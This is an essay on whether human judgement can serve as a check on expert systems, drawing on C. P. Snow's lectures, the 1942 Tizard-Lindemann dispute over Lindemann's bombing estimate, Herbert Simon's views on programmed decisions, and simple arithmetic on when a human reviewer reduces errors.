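# Human judgement as a check on expert systems: the arguments of C. P. Snow and others

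## The question and the terms it needs

A human check on an expert system is a person or group able to notice when the system's decision is wrong and to stop or change it. Anyone who introduces such a system into a hospital or a court is likely to promise that a doctor or judge will check its output before anything happens. The value of that promise depends on what the doctor or judge can see and do. The argument over human checks was first about committees and only later about machines, and the British writer C. P. Snow contributed to both stages.

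### Snow and his worry

Charles Percy Snow (1905–1980) studied chemistry in Leicester, took a doctorate in physics at Cambridge, and gave up research after one of his papers, on making vitamin A, turned out to be wrong. During the Second World War he recruited scientists for government work. In *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, the historian Lisa Jardine (2012) quotes his estimate that he and his colleagues interviewed thirty to forty thousand scientists and engineers during and after the war, about a quarter of those in the country. He also wrote novels, many of them about small groups of clever men making decisions in private. A New York Review of Books notice of his collected lectures described him as excited by power, though less by its outward marks than by "the realities of decision behind the scenes". In 1964 Harold Wilson's Labour government made him a peer and a junior minister at the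 new Ministry of Technology. He resigned, disappointed, after little more than a year.

The worry discussed here dates from 1960, when Snow gave the Godkin Lectures at Harvard, published the next year as *Science and Government*. He argued that in advanced industrial societies "a handful of men: in secret" make the most important choices without first-hand knowledge of what those choices depend on. He was thinking mainly of the decisions to build the fission bomb, to use it, and to go on to the hydrogen bomb, but he thought the same was true of decisions not meant to cause harm, such as those about a nation's health. His main example was a wartime quarrel between two scientific advisers over bombing, which did not involve computers. He soon began discussing computers in his lectures, most fully in a 1965 talk that the magazine *Computers and People* reprinted in 1975.

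### Three claims that travel together

The debate about computers that Snow joined turns on three claims. The wording below is a summary and not his own.

- The shrinkage claim: individual human judgement may count for less and less.
- The understanding claim: citizens cannot understand the systems that govern matters vital to them.
- The spread claim: a viable society needs judgement to be widely spread among its members.

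Judgement, in all three, means reaching a decision by weighing evidence and aims where no agreed rule settles the answer. Adding up a column of figures takes none, deciding whether to operate on a frail patient takes a good deal, and plenty of work falls in between. In 1965 Herbert Simon, the American theorist of organisations, described a continuum from routine, repetitive "programmed" decisions to ill-defined and perhaps unique "non-programmed" ones. A task can move towards the programmed end once somebody finds a rule for it, so the shrinkage claim is partly a prediction about how many tasks will move.

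The three claims are separate, and evidence for one need not be evidence for the others. Suppose a country replaces its tax inspectors with a short published rulebook, which a computer applies. Judgement has shrunk, because nobody weighs individual cases any more. Yet any taxpayer can understand the rules in an evening, and the country might manage well with a few sensible people in a ministry revising them every year. In that country the shrinkage claim is true and the other two are false.

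Snow's nuclear committees show a different pattern, in which only the understanding claim holds. The role of human judgement had not shrunk, since the judgement of a few individuals counted for an enormous amount. But hardly any citizen could follow the physics or see the papers. If those few and their successors happened to choose well, such a society could last a long time with judgement concentrated in so few people. One may doubt that they would choose well, but that doubt is an argument for the spread claim and has to be defended separately.

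A country with juries, town meetings and simple machines might depend on having many people who are used to weighing evidence. It might also have plenty of them, all able to understand the machines. The spread claim would then be true of this country without being a cause for alarm.

The three claims amount to a warning only when combined. Someone who rejects the spread claim can accept the other two calmly, as a description of how the division of labour has changed. The spread claim has a weaker and a stronger version, depending on what "viable" means. A society with too few people able to judge may miss its own mistakes and fail because of them. Or it may catch them well enough but no longer govern itself in any sense its citizens would recognise.

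Snow's own remedy fits the spread claim rather loosely. According to Time magazine's report of the Harvard lectures, he pleaded for more scientists in government, so that less would be left to hunch and political intuition. That would improve the small group of men who make the decisions, and perhaps enlarge it, but it would do little for everyone else. His friend Jacob Bronowski, a mathematician and broadcaster, had a different emphasis. In a 1963 newspaper interview, which Jardine reprints in part, Bronowski rejected government by scientists or by experts of any kind, and complained that politicians who lacked the right background were bringing it about anyway.

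### What an expert system is

In the narrow sense, an expert system is a type of program that Edward Feigenbaum's group at Stanford University began developing around 1965 and businesses adopted widely in the 1980s. Among the early ones, Dendral identified unknown organic molecules and Mycin diagnosed infectious diseases. "Rule-based expert system" is a clearer name for this type of program. Each has a knowledge base of facts and rules, which its builders obtain by questioning human specialists. The rules mostly take the form "if this, then that". An inference engine applies them to the facts and adds the conclusions to the stored facts.

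Two invented rules are enough to show it working:

- Rule 1: if a household's yearly income is below £12,000, then the household is low-income.
- Rule 2: if a household is low-income and someone in it is over 75, then the household qualifies for a heating allowance.

Mrs Hale is 80, lives alone and has £9,000 a year. The inference engine matches her income to Rule 1 and records a new fact, that her household is low-income. That fact and her age together satisfy Rule 2, so she gets the allowance. Programmers call this forward chaining. The engine can also work backwards from the question of whether she qualifies. Rule 2 requires a low-income household, so the engine turns to Rule 1, which requires her income. If her income is missing, the program displays a request for it on the clerk's screen. Either way, the program can print the rules it used as an explanation.

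If the clerk types £90,000 by mistake, Rule 1 no longer applies and Mrs Hale gets nothing. Each step in the printed explanation is valid, but the result is wrong because no rule checks whether the figure is correct. The explanation does include the £90,000, however, and Mrs Hale needs no training in computing to spot the mistake, so the understanding claim looks weak for a program like this one. One selling point of rule-based systems was that doctors or engineers could read and correct the rules themselves, though in practice the rules had a strict formal grammar in which one misplaced comma could cause havoc. The claim is much stronger for a neural network, which has no list of rules for Mrs Hale to read. Its behaviour comes from a great many numbers that a training process has adjusted on examples.

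The example also complicates the claim that judgement shrinks. The clerk exercises none, but somebody exercised quite a lot in choosing £12,000 and 75, weighing the cost of the allowance against the number of cold pensioners. The judgement may have moved higher up the organisation and become harder to see, rather than disappeared. In *Computers and the Mechanization of Judgment*, the computer scientist Mowshowitz (1977) thought something similar was happening in large organisations. He saw no imminent danger of top managers disappearing, but he argued that computer systems altered or replaced many managerial functions, broke complex decisions down into routine procedures and encouraged more elaborate control from above. If he was right, it matters whose judgement shrinks, and the total amount of judgement in an organisation may not tell us much.

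The narrow sense of "expert system" is too limited for this question, so from here on the term means any computer system whose output takes the place of a specialist's decision or advice, however the program works. This includes a score that a judge consults before granting bail and a computer that reports incoming missiles. Whether a system qualifies depends on how people use its output. A spreadsheet that an accountant fills in and may overrule is a tool, but it becomes an expert system in this sense once the office treats its final figure as the accountant's opinion.

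### Two reasons for wanting a person there

People may want a human check for either of two reasons, and it helps to know which, because evidence that refutes one can leave the other unaffected.

The accuracy reason is that a human check makes decisions more often right. Whether it does is a matter of arithmetic. A reviewer can override the system, that is, replace its recommendation with a decision of their own, and overrides can go wrong as well as right. Take decisions with only two possible answers, so that overturning a wrong one always yields the right one. Let $e$ be the share of the system's outputs that are wrong, $c$ the share of those that the reviewer corrects, and $w$ the share of correct outputs that the reviewer mistakenly overturns. The check reduces the number of errors only if

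$$c \, e > w \, (1 - e).$$

Suppose a system gets 100 files in 1,000 wrong, and the reviewer wrongly changes 5% of the 900 correct ones, which is 45 files. The reviewer then has to correct more than 45 of the 100 errors to be worth having. Now suppose a better system gets only 10 files in 1,000 wrong. The same reviewer would wrongly change 5% of the 990 correct files, or about 50. Even if the reviewer caught all 10 errors, the office would end up with about 50 mistakes instead of 10.

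So the accuracy reason for human review tends to weaken as systems improve, unless reviewers learn to override more selectively. The numbers are invented, and the calculation treats all errors as equally bad, which they seldom are. The check is still worthwhile if the ten errors would each kill someone and the fifty would each do trivial harm.

The legitimacy reason is that we owe people an answerable decision-maker, even where accuracy does not improve. A speaker in *Algorithms Eliminate Noise*, a recorded University of Oxford seminar, gives a version of this argument. Even if we could see exactly how an algorithm reaches its decisions, the process would be unlikely to resemble a human judge's reasoning, and so it might supply the wrong kind of justification. If we solved that problem too, many people would still find it dehumanising for machines, rather than their fellow citizens, to take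 the hard decisions about their most basic interests. The speaker wonders whether this would damage the reciprocity and solidarity that a democracy hopes for.

Even a correct refusal may wrong Mrs Hale if there is nobody she can ask to account for it, so this objection would stand however low the error rate. But she might prefer a program that treats her exactly as it treats her neighbour to an official who has slept badly. It is also not clear that having a person involved is enough, since a clerk who signs every refusal but cannot change any gives her little more than a name on the letter.

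### What a check needs

That clerk raises the question of what a person needs in order to count as a check. Four things seem necessary: time, understanding, information independent of the system, and the authority to overrule it. This working list comes from no author in the debate. It provides a way to compare the later cases, which range from the wartime bombing forecast to proofs written by machines.

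The most obvious thing a reviewer needs is time. If the office allows forty seconds a file, the clerk can't assess the decision. How much time is enough depends on the decision and how soon its effects become irreversible. A decision about a heating allowance can wait a week, but many decisions are more urgent.

Understanding means knowing enough to recognise a wrong answer, which may be much less than knowing how the system works. To recognise a wrong answer, Mrs Hale's clerk needs to know what the allowance is for and what sort of household ought to get it, but does not need to know about forward chaining. The condition is much more demanding in cases where nobody can judge the answer without following the process that led to it.

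Independent information is the condition most easily overlooked. A check that takes all its facts from the system can find mistakes in the reasoning but will tend to miss mistakes in the facts. A conscientious clerk who has a whole afternoon and understands both rules perfectly will still confirm the refusal if the only evidence is the screen that shows £90,000. Asking a colleague to look at the same screen does not help, but telephoning Mrs Hale does, because she knows her income independently of the computer.

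Authority means that the clerk can grant the allowance against the system's output without facing a burden that would deter any sensible employee. If every override takes a four-page form and a conversation with a manager, the clerk has little authority in practice. Human oversight is a legal or organisational duty to have a person supervise a system and be able to overrule it. It may secure the formal power to overrule without ensuring that the other three conditions are met.

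A clerk with enough time, the relevant knowledge, Mrs Hale's bank statement and the authority to overturn the refusal may still let it stand because the computer is usually right. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output even when other available evidence shows that it is wrong. Deskilling, the loss of a person's ability to do a task after a system has been doing it, happens more slowly and weakens the clerk's understanding. A clerk who last assessed a claim by hand ten years ago may no longer recognise an unusual one.

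## The Tizard and Lindemann dispute: expert advice that nobody could check

On 29 November 1960, in the first of his Harvard lectures, Snow began telling the story of Henry Tizard and Frederick Lindemann, two British scientists who were friends for more than twenty-five years and then became bitter enemies. Featherstone (1960) wrote in *Snow Gives First Godkin Lecture* that the talk sounded almost like a novelist's account.

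Snow wanted the story to explain how governments make what he called cardinal choices, those that determine "in the crudest sense whether we live or die". In the *Godkin Lecture Series at Harvard University; Lecture #1* (1960), he claimed that Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union all made such choices in effectively the same way, regardless of their constitutions. He acknowledged that he had known both men, that he greatly admired Tizard, and that Tizard's family had given him free access to Tizard's diaries and papers. He drew most of his evidence from these, so the story is well documented, but mainly from one side.

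### Radar, 1935

In the mid-1930s Britain had almost no defence against bombers. Tizard, a chemist who had become a senior official, chaired a small committee to find out whether science could help. His colleagues included A. V. Hill, a physiologist with a Nobel Prize, and Patrick Blackett, a physicist and former naval officer who later won one. Their best idea was radar, which then amounted to a few primitive and secret experiments. Nobody could run a decisive test for months. As Snow tells it, they reasoned that either radar would work or there was no defence at all, so they backed it and began preparing officers to use it before anyone had proved that it worked.

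Lindemann, an Oxford physics professor, joined Tizard's committee in July 1935 through his friend Winston Churchill. Churchill was out of office and attacking the government for neglecting defence. To quieten him, ministers offered him a seat on a related committee, and he accepted on condition that Lindemann joined Tizard's. According to Snow, Lindemann told his new colleagues within half an hour that their priority for radar was a disgrace. He preferred infra-red detection and "aerial mines", explosives placed in the path of enemy aircraft. Snow wondered whether Lindemann hated Tizard enough to oppose any idea of his, or was simply "attached to his own views", as The Harvard Crimson's *Snow Continues Parable of Government Policy* (1960) reported. Snow's *The Policy Clash* (1961), the broadcast version of the second lecture, describes how Lindemann lost the argument and had to leave the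 committee, then returned as chief scientific adviser when Churchill became prime minister in 1940, while Tizard lost his position.

Lindemann's defenders objected to this history. The physicist R. V. Jones, who had worked in wartime scientific intelligence, answered Snow's book in *Scientists at war* (1961), a series of articles in The Times. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Snow's Appendix Answers Critics*, Snow conceded in a postscript the next year that Lindemann may have recognised radar's importance from the start, but insisted that he almost fatally hampered it by putting his own gimmicks first.

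The concession makes Lindemann look less foolish. While radar was unproved, it was sensible to keep pursuing other ideas, though giving them priority is harder to defend. The radar story also raises a difficulty for Snow. The blog Memex quotes a summary of Snow's argument that the Battle of Britain would have gone very differently without a small group of advisers working in secret. If so, a few men working in secret also made the good choice, so secrecy and small numbers cannot by themselves explain why the later choice went wrong.

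### The bombing paper, 1942

By 1942 Lindemann was Lord Cherwell and sat in the government. On 30 March he sent Churchill a short paper on what British bombers could do to German towns. He built the estimate from a few figures:

- In raids on Birmingham, Hull and elsewhere, a ton of bombs on a built-up area had demolished 20 to 40 dwellings and made 100 to 200 people homeless.
- Each new bomber would fly about fourteen missions in its life and carry about 3 tons each time, which comes to roughly 40 tons.
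- British factories would produce about 10,000 heavy bombers by the middle of 1943.
- Half of the bombs would land on built-up areas.

Multiplied out, this gives

$$10{,}000 \times 40 \times \tfrac{1}{2} \times (100 \text{ to } 200) = 20 \text{ to } 40 \text{ million people made homeless.}$$

About 22 million Germans lived in the country's 58 largest towns. Lindemann concluded that most of them would lose their homes, and he saw little doubt that this would break the people's spirit.

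In the passage that Jardine quotes, Snow says Lindemann promised that a total concentration on bombing could destroy half the houses in German towns of more than 50,000 people within about eighteen months. The bombers would aim at working-class districts, since middle-class houses had too much space around them and bombs would be wasted on them. Lindemann's paper of 30 March counted people instead of houses and covered only towns of more than 100,000. Both versions predict destruction on a similar scale, but anyone comparing the forecast with the outcome needs to know which version they are testing.

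The multiplication is correct, and Churchill could have checked it by hand. The weaknesses are in the input figures, as with the clerk's mistyped £90,000. Tizard wrote to Lindemann on 15 April to question them. He expected 7,000 bombers instead of 10,000, thought it unlikely that more than a quarter of the bombs would land on target, and did not expect the new navigation aids to be ready before 1943. The first two corrections alone reduce the estimate to about a third, since $0.7 \times 0.5 = 0.35$. In Snow's account Tizard found the estimate five times too high, so he must have discounted something else, perhaps for the late navigation aids. Blackett, who by then ran operational research (the statistical study of military operations) for the Navy, worked separately. He found the estimate six times too high, according to a recollection quoted in Spartacus Educational's *Henry Tizard*.

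Lindemann had reason to know that half was a generous assumption. The Centre for Scientific Archives' catalogue of his papers lists the accuracy of British bombing among the accepted views he was known for questioning. In 1941 he had one of his assistants compare 633 target photographs with the bomber crews' claims. Fewer than a third of the attacking aircraft had come within five miles of their target. Seven months after this check, the best available on the Air Force's claims, he sent the prime minister an estimate that relied on a large improvement in accuracy.

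Neither correction affects the last step of Lindemann's argument, that losing their homes would break people's spirit. For the raids on Hull and Birmingham, Lindemann relied on researchers working under the scientists Solly Zuckerman and J. D. Bernal, who answered his questions. Their full study came out on 8 April, nine days after his paper. They had found anxiety in the two towns but no mass anti-social behaviour and no measurable effect on health. The evidence that Germans would give up was thin, even if every bomb had landed where Lindemann hoped. Snow concentrates on the count of houses and gives this weakness much less attention.

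### How far apart they were

Tizard and Lindemann were arguing about where to send aircraft, and Tizard did not oppose the plan on humanitarian grounds. According to a reviewer in The Spectator (1965), he compared the plan's likely results with the men and industry it would take, and concluded that attacking German submarines would be more worthwhile.

The disagreement looks less like a quarrel over sums in their letters than in Snow's account. Tizard, in a minute to Lindemann (Lord Cherwell) of 20 April 1942, doubted that the bombing policy could be decisive before the middle of 1943. Lindemann replied that he had made the calculation for the prime minister's benefit and not as statistical analysis. He argued in his letter of 22 April that even an intensive campaign based on Tizard's low figures would be catastrophic for Germany. Sinclair, the air minister, gave Tizard a milder answer on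 30 April. He agreed that bombing would be decisive only with a much larger force, but thought that it could already make an important contribution alongside other operations.

Snow told his audience that everyone agreed the offensive would not be worth concentrating on if Tizard's figures were right, but Lindemann disagreed and said so at the time. Correcting the arithmetic would have weakened his case but might not have changed his mind.

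Lindemann also had some support from outside his own office. Baker, an Air Staff officer, compared Lindemann's figure for the tonnage needed to do decisive damage with one from Arthur Tedder, a senior RAF commander. In a minute to Norman Bottomley of 2 April 1942, Baker reported only slight differences and agreed that 250,000 tons would be enough. This comparison tested the estimate of the tonnage Germany could not withstand, but not how much the bombers could deliver to the right place. The Air Staff had also based its own forecast the previous autumn on the damage to British cities, so agreement among these estimates may be weaker evidence than it appears.

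### Ten times too high

Snow ended the story with a post-war finding that Lindemann's estimate had been ten times too high. By Snow's figures, Lindemann forecast that bombing would destroy 50% of the houses, Tizard's correction implied 10%, Blackett's about 8%, and the bombers achieved about 5%. The two critics' estimates were therefore also too high, by a factor of nearly two.

Snow first credited the tenfold figure to the post-war bombing survey. In a letter to the Earl of Birkenhead of 20 May 1961, Zuckerman traced it to a memorial lecture on Tizard by Blackett, and added that the American survey's report on housing contained nothing about an overestimate by Lindemann. Jardine notes that Snow's postscript supplied a better reference, the British official history of the bombing. Comparing the forecast to the outcome is also difficult because Lindemann assumed that a certain number of bombers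 would be sent against houses by a certain date. If commanders had fewer aircraft or sent them elsewhere, part of the shortfall reflects a change of plan and not a mistake about how much damage a ton of bombs does. The claim that he was badly wrong is well supported, since two competent people had said so beforehand using different reasoning, but the exact multiple is less certain.

Opinions also differ on whether the campaign itself failed. In an article that Snow quoted in the postscript, Blackett called it "an expensive failure" and pointed out that German war production went on rising. The official historians, Webster and Frankland (1961), were more favourable in *The Strategic Air Offensive Against Germany 1939-1945*. They described Bomber Command as weak and ineffective at first, but judged that together with the American air forces it became "of decisive importance" in Germany's defeat.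 They were describing the force at the end of the war, so their verdict does not vindicate a forecast for the middle of 1943, but it does mean that a bad estimate could have supported a policy that eventually had some value.

### Courts and committees

Snow described both quarrels as closed politics, in which a few people decide and nobody can appeal to a wider body of opinion such as an electorate. He distinguished this from open politics. The radar story contains both, since Churchill denounced the government in public while Tizard's committee worked in secret. Snow thought Churchill's public attacks and the committee's work had practically nothing to do with each other.

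Snow divided closed politics into three forms. In committee politics, members argue round a table and colleagues can outvote any one of them. Hierarchical politics takes place along a chain of command, where even the person at the top needs people lower down to cooperate. In court politics, someone gets his way through one person with great power. Snow thought Lindemann's friendship with Churchill was as pure an example of this as one could find.

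Snow's warning against giving one scientist isolated power among non-scientists is probably the most useful idea in the lectures, because it explains why Lindemann lost in 1935 and won in 1942. He was equally sure of himself both times, but on the committee he faced several scientists who understood the subject and could outvote him, whereas at Churchill's side he was the only one. Snow thought such power was dangerous however wise the scientist was, so his rule does not depend on disliking Lindemann. "We must never tolerate a scientific overlord again," he wrote in the postscript. Two episodes do not prove a rule, however, and much else had changed by 1942.

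A writer in The Spectator (1962) thought this was the question that mattered, and that Snow had obscured it with gossip by telling it through two famous enemies. A ban on scientific overlords would be hard to enforce, because nobody can stop a prime minister from having a confidant, and ministers still have to make the final decision. One alternative would be a scientific general staff, a permanent body whose members would test one another's advice before it reached ministers. This would make it harder for one adviser's estimate to go unchallenged, though the prime minister would not have to accept the challenge.

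Snow added two warnings about temperament. The first was about the "euphoria of gadgets", his phrase for the excitement that leads an adviser to overrate a favourite device. The second was about secrecy, which he thought could be just as intoxicating, because people enjoy holding secrets and become more confident as fewer others can contradict them. The aerial mines fit the first warning well, but the bombing paper fits it less easily, because the RAF was itself committed to bombers and hardly needed Lindemann's enthusiasm. Snow also felt the attraction of secrecy himself. A reviewer of one of his novels in The Spectator (1964) observed that he declared for open politics while the people he admired all seemed to belong to the closed kind.

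### More scientists

As a remedy, Snow wanted scientists active at many levels of government, chiefly for their foresight. He thought administrators become expert at short-term solutions, while scientists are used to asking what will happen further ahead. He wanted enough people around each decision who could follow a technical argument, but he did not want scientists to rule, as Jardine rightly stresses.

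In *Salesmen in Power*, his 1961 review for The Spectator, the historian Geoffrey Barraclough admired the book but doubted its remedy. He pointed out that many non-scientists had questioned the assumptions behind the bombing. He also thought that scientists in the ministries would not have improved some disastrous decisions, such as the British attack on Egypt over the Suez Canal in 1956. He worried about the operator, a clever person who can make a complicated proposal simple enough to sell. An operator need not be a scientist, and Lindemann's scientific training did not stop him from being an operator.

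In *Science, Scientists, and Politics* (1987), the American educator Robert Hutchins began by repudiating Snow for suggesting that scientists deserve special trust. Hutchins, a former university president, claimed to know academic politics, which he considered the worst kind, and said that in his experience scientists were the worst academic politicians. He was joking and had no study to cite, but Snow's story rather supports him. Tizard and Lindemann were both distinguished scientists, and their feud damaged the advice Britain received.

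Snow could reply that his remedy only requires enough scientists to catch one another's mistakes, and that they need not be nicer than other people. That is a good reply, but it makes foresight less important than he thought. Lindemann's paper was itself scientific foresight, a physicist's forecast for the next fifteen months. Two later calculations, by people who had no stake in the first, exposed its faults.

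### A missing check, or an overruled one

Several people checked Lindemann's figures, and quickly. Tizard found serious faults within about two weeks, and Blackett found them independently. Hill, who was also a member of Parliament, had already told the House of Commons that most British bombs hit nothing of importance, so doubts about the bombing were already partly public. The Cabinet asked a High Court judge, John Singleton, to examine the competing claims. He reported on 20 May that he doubted Germany would withstand twelve or eighteen months of continuous and increasing bombing if Russia could hold it on land, and the offensive went ahead.

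A check must be able to stop or change a decision, so Tizard was only a well-informed critic. He had the knowledge to judge the estimate, his own sources and enough time to use them, but no power. Churchill and the Cabinet had the power but lacked the training to tell which of two eminent scientists had the better figures. Singleton gave them a fresh opinion, but he was not a scientist, and his conclusion was about German endurance, on which neither scientist had much evidence. Each of the four conditions of a check was met by someone in London that spring, but no one person or committee met them all.

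It is more accurate to say that Tizard was overruled, although that makes the process sound more orderly than it was. The Air Ministry had told Bomber Command to attack German morale and industrial workers on 14 February, more than six weeks before Lindemann wrote his paper. His figures helped ministers and air marshals defend a policy that had already started by the time Tizard challenged them. Blackett later confessed to "a haunting sense of personal failure" and wondered whether he and Tizard might have changed the decision by being more persuasive. Snow thought they were also handicapped by having no alternative as simple and unified. They could propose using more aircraft against submarines, which they considered a better use of them, but this was not a plan for defeating Germany.

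## Snow on computers and decisions, 1961 to 1965

Five months after the Harvard lectures, Snow spoke about his worry over secret decisions to an audience interested in computers. During the centenary of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), its School of Industrial Management organised eight lectures on "Management and the Computer of the Future", with a grant from the computer manufacturer IBM. The organisers chose the title of Snow's lecture, "Scientists and Decision Making".

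### The MIT lecture

Computers and Automation (1961), a trade magazine, printed the programme in advance. Snow was to speak on 5 May 1961, with Howard Johnson, the school's dean, as chair. Two MIT professors, Elting Morison, a historian of American technology, and Norbert Wiener, a mathematician, were to reply. Wiener had warned in a 1960 paper that machines might act too fast for people to correct them.

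The programme described Snow as an "author and critic", while most of the other speakers worked with computers. Alan Perlis opened the series by arguing that university students should be taught programming, Jay Forrester treated managers' decisions as a feedback system, and Herbert Simon spoke on the simulation of human thinking.

Greenberger (1962) collected the lectures in *Management and the computer of the future*, which the M.I.T. Press reissued in 1965 as *Computers and the world of the future*.

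Although Snow gave the lecture, any of the three men on the platform might have made the shrinkage, understanding and spread claims. The understanding claim resembles what Snow had said at Harvard. A concern for the individual would suit Morison, whom Invention & Technology's *Technology And The Human Dimension* quotes as believing that the technological universe "should be designed to fit and serve the human dimension". It would also suit Wiener. But these are guesses from what the men said on other occasions. The programme and the library catalogues establish the date, the speakers and the publication. Only a record of the discussion could show who made which claim, and without one it is safer to leave all three unattributed.

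The philosopher Stephen Toulmin restated Snow's Harvard complaint about secret decisions and made it sound more hopeless. In *Scientist-Overlord*, Toulmin (1962) took Snow to be saying that scientists' arguments on vital political questions "are never—could never be—explained to the electorate". A less secretive government could start explaining the arguments immediately, but if they could never be explained, publishing every document would change nothing. Lindemann's bombing estimate supports only the milder claim that the arguments are never explained, because it was a short multiplication that any newspaper reader could have followed if a newspaper had been allowed to print it.

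### The Philadelphia talk

On 27 January 1965, Snow, by then a junior minister at the Ministry of Technology, spoke at the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia. Computers and People reprinted the talk, "Science and the Advanced Society", ten years later. Snow defined an advanced society as one that had solved the brutal problems, so that its people had enough to eat, somewhere to live and some medical care, and could read. He thought that about a third of the world had got that far. He discussed computers, but spent more of the talk on hunger in the other two-thirds.

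Snow thought the computer was by far the most remarkable kind of machine anyone had made, and was about to transform people's lives. It could collect and analyse information as well as calculate. Some physicists had told him that by 2000 they would be able to build one better than any existing human brain in every respect, including imagination and creative power. "I don't believe this," he said, without giving a reason. But he considered the physicists sensible, and to him their claim showed how remarkable the machines were and how little anyone knew about them.

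Snow also told a story about an Englishwoman with an income of about $6,000 a year whose bank told her that she was £2,300,000 in credit. At the exchange rate of the time, that was more than a thousand years' income. He told it only as an example of the nonsense that computers sometimes produced, but it is also a small example of a human check. The woman could recognise the error without knowing anything about the bank's computer because she knew roughly how much money she had, though she might never have noticed an error of £23.

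Snow's next, more troubling prediction was that computers would record every payment people made or received, and that many details of their private lives would be "at the service of a central government". This would make central government much easier. Snow said it obviously had disadvantages, but the main one he mentioned was psychological, that people might feel submerged by the technological tide. He wanted society to use all its compassion to prevent this.

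That is an odd response to his own prediction. A government that knows what everyone earns and spends has gained power over people, whether or not they feel submerged. Compassion might make them feel better, but it would give them no way to correct a false record or refuse an unjust use of a true one. A few years earlier Snow had warned at Harvard about the danger of giving one adviser power that nobody could challenge, but in Philadelphia he did not ask who could challenge the officials with the computers.

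The prediction was reasonable. Mamo's dissertation on the history of computing, *Post-Industrial Engineering* (2011), describes how governments of the period used computers to analyse censuses and process social security payments, and how the large organisations that could afford the machines used them to centralise and expand their records on individuals. Some of Snow's contemporaries were alarmed by the sort of state this could produce. In *The Anarchist and the Technocrat*, whose title refers to the critic Herbert Read and Snow respectively, Adams explains that twentieth-century anarchists tended to describe the state in mechanical metaphors, which drew attention to the danger of technocracy, or rule by technical experts.

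#### Who would still have work

Snow expected computers to do a great many of the jobs people then did. He thought that with enough foresight society could soften most of the practical effects, but he saw no easy answer to one long-term effect. Perhaps 10% or 20% of the population would have to work extremely hard, and managers would have more and harder tasks than ever before. As much as 80% would be underemployed, as far as anyone could see, for ever.

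On this forecast, the total amount of human judgement need not fall, but it would become concentrated in the people who still had demanding jobs. In a workforce of 25 million, 10% is two and a half million people, far more than the "handful" in Snow's Harvard lectures. His percentages show how many people would do difficult work, not how many would take part in a particular decision. A society might have millions of busy managers and still leave its most serious choices to a dozen of them, or it might have very few specialists in any one subject and let all of them argue in public.

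He feared that the 80% would suffer more from a lack of purpose than from a lack of influence, and that they would become bored and feel that society "isn't theirs". Even so, he said he would accept the bargain if he had to choose, because most people who had ever lived had worked all their lives for very little. He also thought the problem could wait, because for the next hundred years or more people in rich countries could find plenty of purpose in helping poor countries to feed themselves.

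Snow was an optimist. He called despair a vice and imagined that people in the future would find his generation's fears slightly absurd. He did not argue for putting a person in charge of checking what computers decided. A writer in the Virginia Quarterly Review later counted him, with Aldous Huxley, among the English critics who saw a totalitarian danger in modern mass communication. That description fits his warning about closed politics at Harvard better than the speech he gave as a minister in Philadelphia. Snow was much more pessimistic about secret committees than about computers, and combining the two views makes him seem more consistent than he was.

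### Simon and the manager's job

Snow assumed in his forecast that managers would keep their jobs. Simon, who was due to speak in the MIT series six weeks before Snow, did not accept that assumption. In 1960 he had argued that computers would eventually make managers' non-programmed decisions as well as their routine ones.

Few people disputed that machines could make routine decisions. A rule such as "order more bolts when stock falls below 200" is easy to program. According to Mamo, the research that became known as artificial intelligence grew out of studies of office work, in an attempt to automate the routine decisions of large organisations. Simon's bolder claim was about decisions with no such rule, such as whether to open a second factory. He thought that "judgement", which people say these decisions take, was a name for a process that nobody had yet described in enough detail to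 program.

He and his colleague Allen Newell had a candidate for the process. They thought that people solve unfamiliar problems by searching through possibilities, with rules of thumb, or heuristics, to keep the search short. Their program, the General Problem Solver, worked in roughly this way:

- Compare the present situation with the goal and find a difference between them.
- Choose an action known to reduce that kind of difference.
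- If something prevents the action, make removing the obstacle a new goal and begin again.

Suppose a firm cannot fill its orders. The difference is a shortage of output, which a night shift would reduce. The firm has no trained workers for a night shift, so finding them becomes the new goal, and a training course would help. The course needs an instructor, and the program continues in this way until it reaches something the firm can do today, without having started with a rule that a firm short of output should hire an instructor.

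This makes it harder to state the claim that judgement is shrinking. Where no agreed rule settles the answer, a program that searches with fallible rules of thumb might itself be exercising judgement. There could then be more judgement than before, with less of it coming from people. Anyone who objected to this outcome would have to explain why it matters that the judgement is human, since judgement itself would not be disappearing.

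The obvious objection to Simon is that someone has to give the program its goal. The firm in the example wants to fill its orders, but its owners may have to decide whether to accept lower profits so that nobody works at night, and the program cannot begin until they have chosen. Simon could answer that most managers also pursue goals set by their superiors. That is a good answer for middle managers, but it works less well for the people at the top, who have to choose between conflicting aims, and for the citizens who have to live with their choices.

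Progress was slower than Simon had hoped. By the early 1970s computers were taking over entire decisions less often, and they had barely touched many others. This slow decade is evidence against Simon's timetable, but little evidence against his view in principle. If he was right, Snow's hard-working ten or twenty per cent would be only a temporary class, and its members would eventually have to look for a purpose like everyone else.

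### The argument for a human check

The Philadelphia talk contains no argument for a human check, so the one below is constructed from the worries of Snow's time and the steps needed to connect them. It is not any one speaker's argument.

1. Expert systems will sometimes be wrong about matters that are vital to people.
2. People can notice some of these errors when no available machine would.
3. The people who do the checking will understand enough to correct more harm than they cause.
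4. They will have the time and the authority to act before the harm is done.
5. A few checkers cannot be relied on to correct one another, so a society needs many people who are able to judge.

If all five premises are true, a viable society needs human checks on its expert systems and many people capable of providing them. Only the second premise depends on machines staying limited. Faster machines may also make it harder to act in time, but a machine can be fast without being intelligent.

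#### Will the systems be wrong?

The first premise is the safest because it requires only that some errors remain and that some of them matter, even if better machines make fewer. Snow's bank customer had already encountered one, and a system can also carry out an instruction that its owners should not have given.

#### What can people see that machines cannot?

Snow did not believe in a machine superior to the brain in every respect. This seems to support the second premise, since people who will always be better at something may always catch some mistakes that machines miss. But his story about the bank shows how easily a machine can take over part of a person's role as a check. The bank could add a rule that holds back any deposit larger than ten years of a customer's usual income. The rule would catch the £2,300,000 at any hour, without troubling the customer.

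People may still be useful as a check on a machine that is better than they are. Suppose a machine and a person make the same 10,000 decisions, each with two possible answers. The machine gets 1% wrong, the person gets 5% wrong, and their mistakes are unrelated.

| | Person right | Person wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Machine right | 9,405 | 495 |
| Machine wrong | 95 | 5 |

The person and the machine disagree in 590 cases, and the machine is right in 495 of them. If the person overrules the machine whenever they disagree, the number of errors rises from 100 to 500. But the disagreements are very useful for showing which cases to investigate, because if somebody can find the right answer in all 590, only 5 errors are left.

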